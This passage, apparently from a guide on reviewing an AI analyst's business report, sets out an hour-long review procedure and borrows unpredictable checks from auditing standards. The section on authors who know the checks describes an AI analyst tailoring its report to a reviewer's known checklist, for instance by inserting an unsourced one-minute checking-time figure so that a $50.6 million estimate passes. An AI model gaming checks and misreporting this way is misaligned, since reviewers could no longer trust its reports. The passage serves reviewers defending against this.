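3. Minutes 20 to 30: compare the list with the calculation and mark what is missing. The reviewer should look at the formula as well as the text, because AI analysts sometimes mention a problem and then ignore it in the calculation. The support for doing this by hand comes from Litvak, whose seven planted errors that no AI system found were all omissions.

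4. Minutes 30 to 45: give rough odds to the two or three most doubtful assumptions, estimate what each answer is worth, and pursue the most valuable one outside the report. A phone call to someone who has used the tool for a month is one way to do this. The ranking follows Jackson and colleagues, and the advice to leave the report follows the audit rule on omitted items.

5. Minutes 45 to 53: read the AI reviewer's objections and set aside any that could not move the result past the break-even point, even in combination. Many real errors don't affect the conclusion, and each one takes minutes to confirm. Use what remains of this time to check one or two claims at random.

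6. Minutes 53 to 60: write down the condition on which the recommendation depends, and what nobody has checked. The Federal Reserve's guidance covers the case where a bank must use a model before validating it. The bank should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider limiting its use. For the office tool, that could mean a three-month contract for 500 staff.

The first step has the weakest support. It depends on the reviewer knowing the work, and a manager who has never used such a tool might leave checking time off the list too. The study of spatial biologists cites an experiment in which people gave more weight to a wrong AI estimate when it matched their own initial error. A reviewer whose list has the same gap as the report could come away more confident than before. Having someone who does the work write the list would help.

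The order matters most for the arithmetic, which many people would check first. Software can redo a multiplication in seconds.

### When the author knows the checks

If reviewers always follow the same procedure, authors can learn what to hide. The IAASB's international auditing standard *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) notes that staff who know an auditor's usual procedures may be better able to conceal fraud.

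Something similar can happen without any intent to deceive if an AI analyst was trained on reviewers' approval, or if a client pastes the reviewer's checklist into the prompt. An analyst that expects a question about checking time may include a realistic allowance for it, which is welcome. But it may instead add an unsourced line that puts checking at one minute per task. The tool would still appear to be worth $50.6 million, and a reviewer who asked only whether the report mentioned checking time would be satisfied.

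ISA 240 therefore requires auditors to make some of their procedures unpredictable. They might test items too small to be material, change the timing of a test or visit a site unannounced. The PCAOB has done the same with its inspections of audit firms. It used to choose which audits to inspect mainly by risk, then added random selections to make it harder for firms to prepare, according to CFO, a publication for finance executives. There was no evidence at the time that firms could predict the choices.

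Random checks do little for a single report. Say the reviewer can check ten of 50 claims, and spends eight checks where decisive errors usually are and two on claims picked at random from the other 42. If the author has put the error among those 42, the random checks have about a 5% chance of finding it. Over twenty reports with one such error in each, the chance of catching at least one rises to 62%. That could be enough to deter a consultancy that wants to keep its client. An AI analyst has no reputation to protect, so catching an error helps only if someone changes the prompt, the training or the supplier.

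Random checks of a report's claims also can't reveal what the report omits, just as an auditor who samples recorded purchases can't find unrecorded ones. The reviewer can get around this by picking a random name from the tool's list of users and asking that person to go through their last task, from opening the tool to sending the document. The author can't know in advance who will be picked, and the answer will include any time spent on corrections, whether or not the report includes it.
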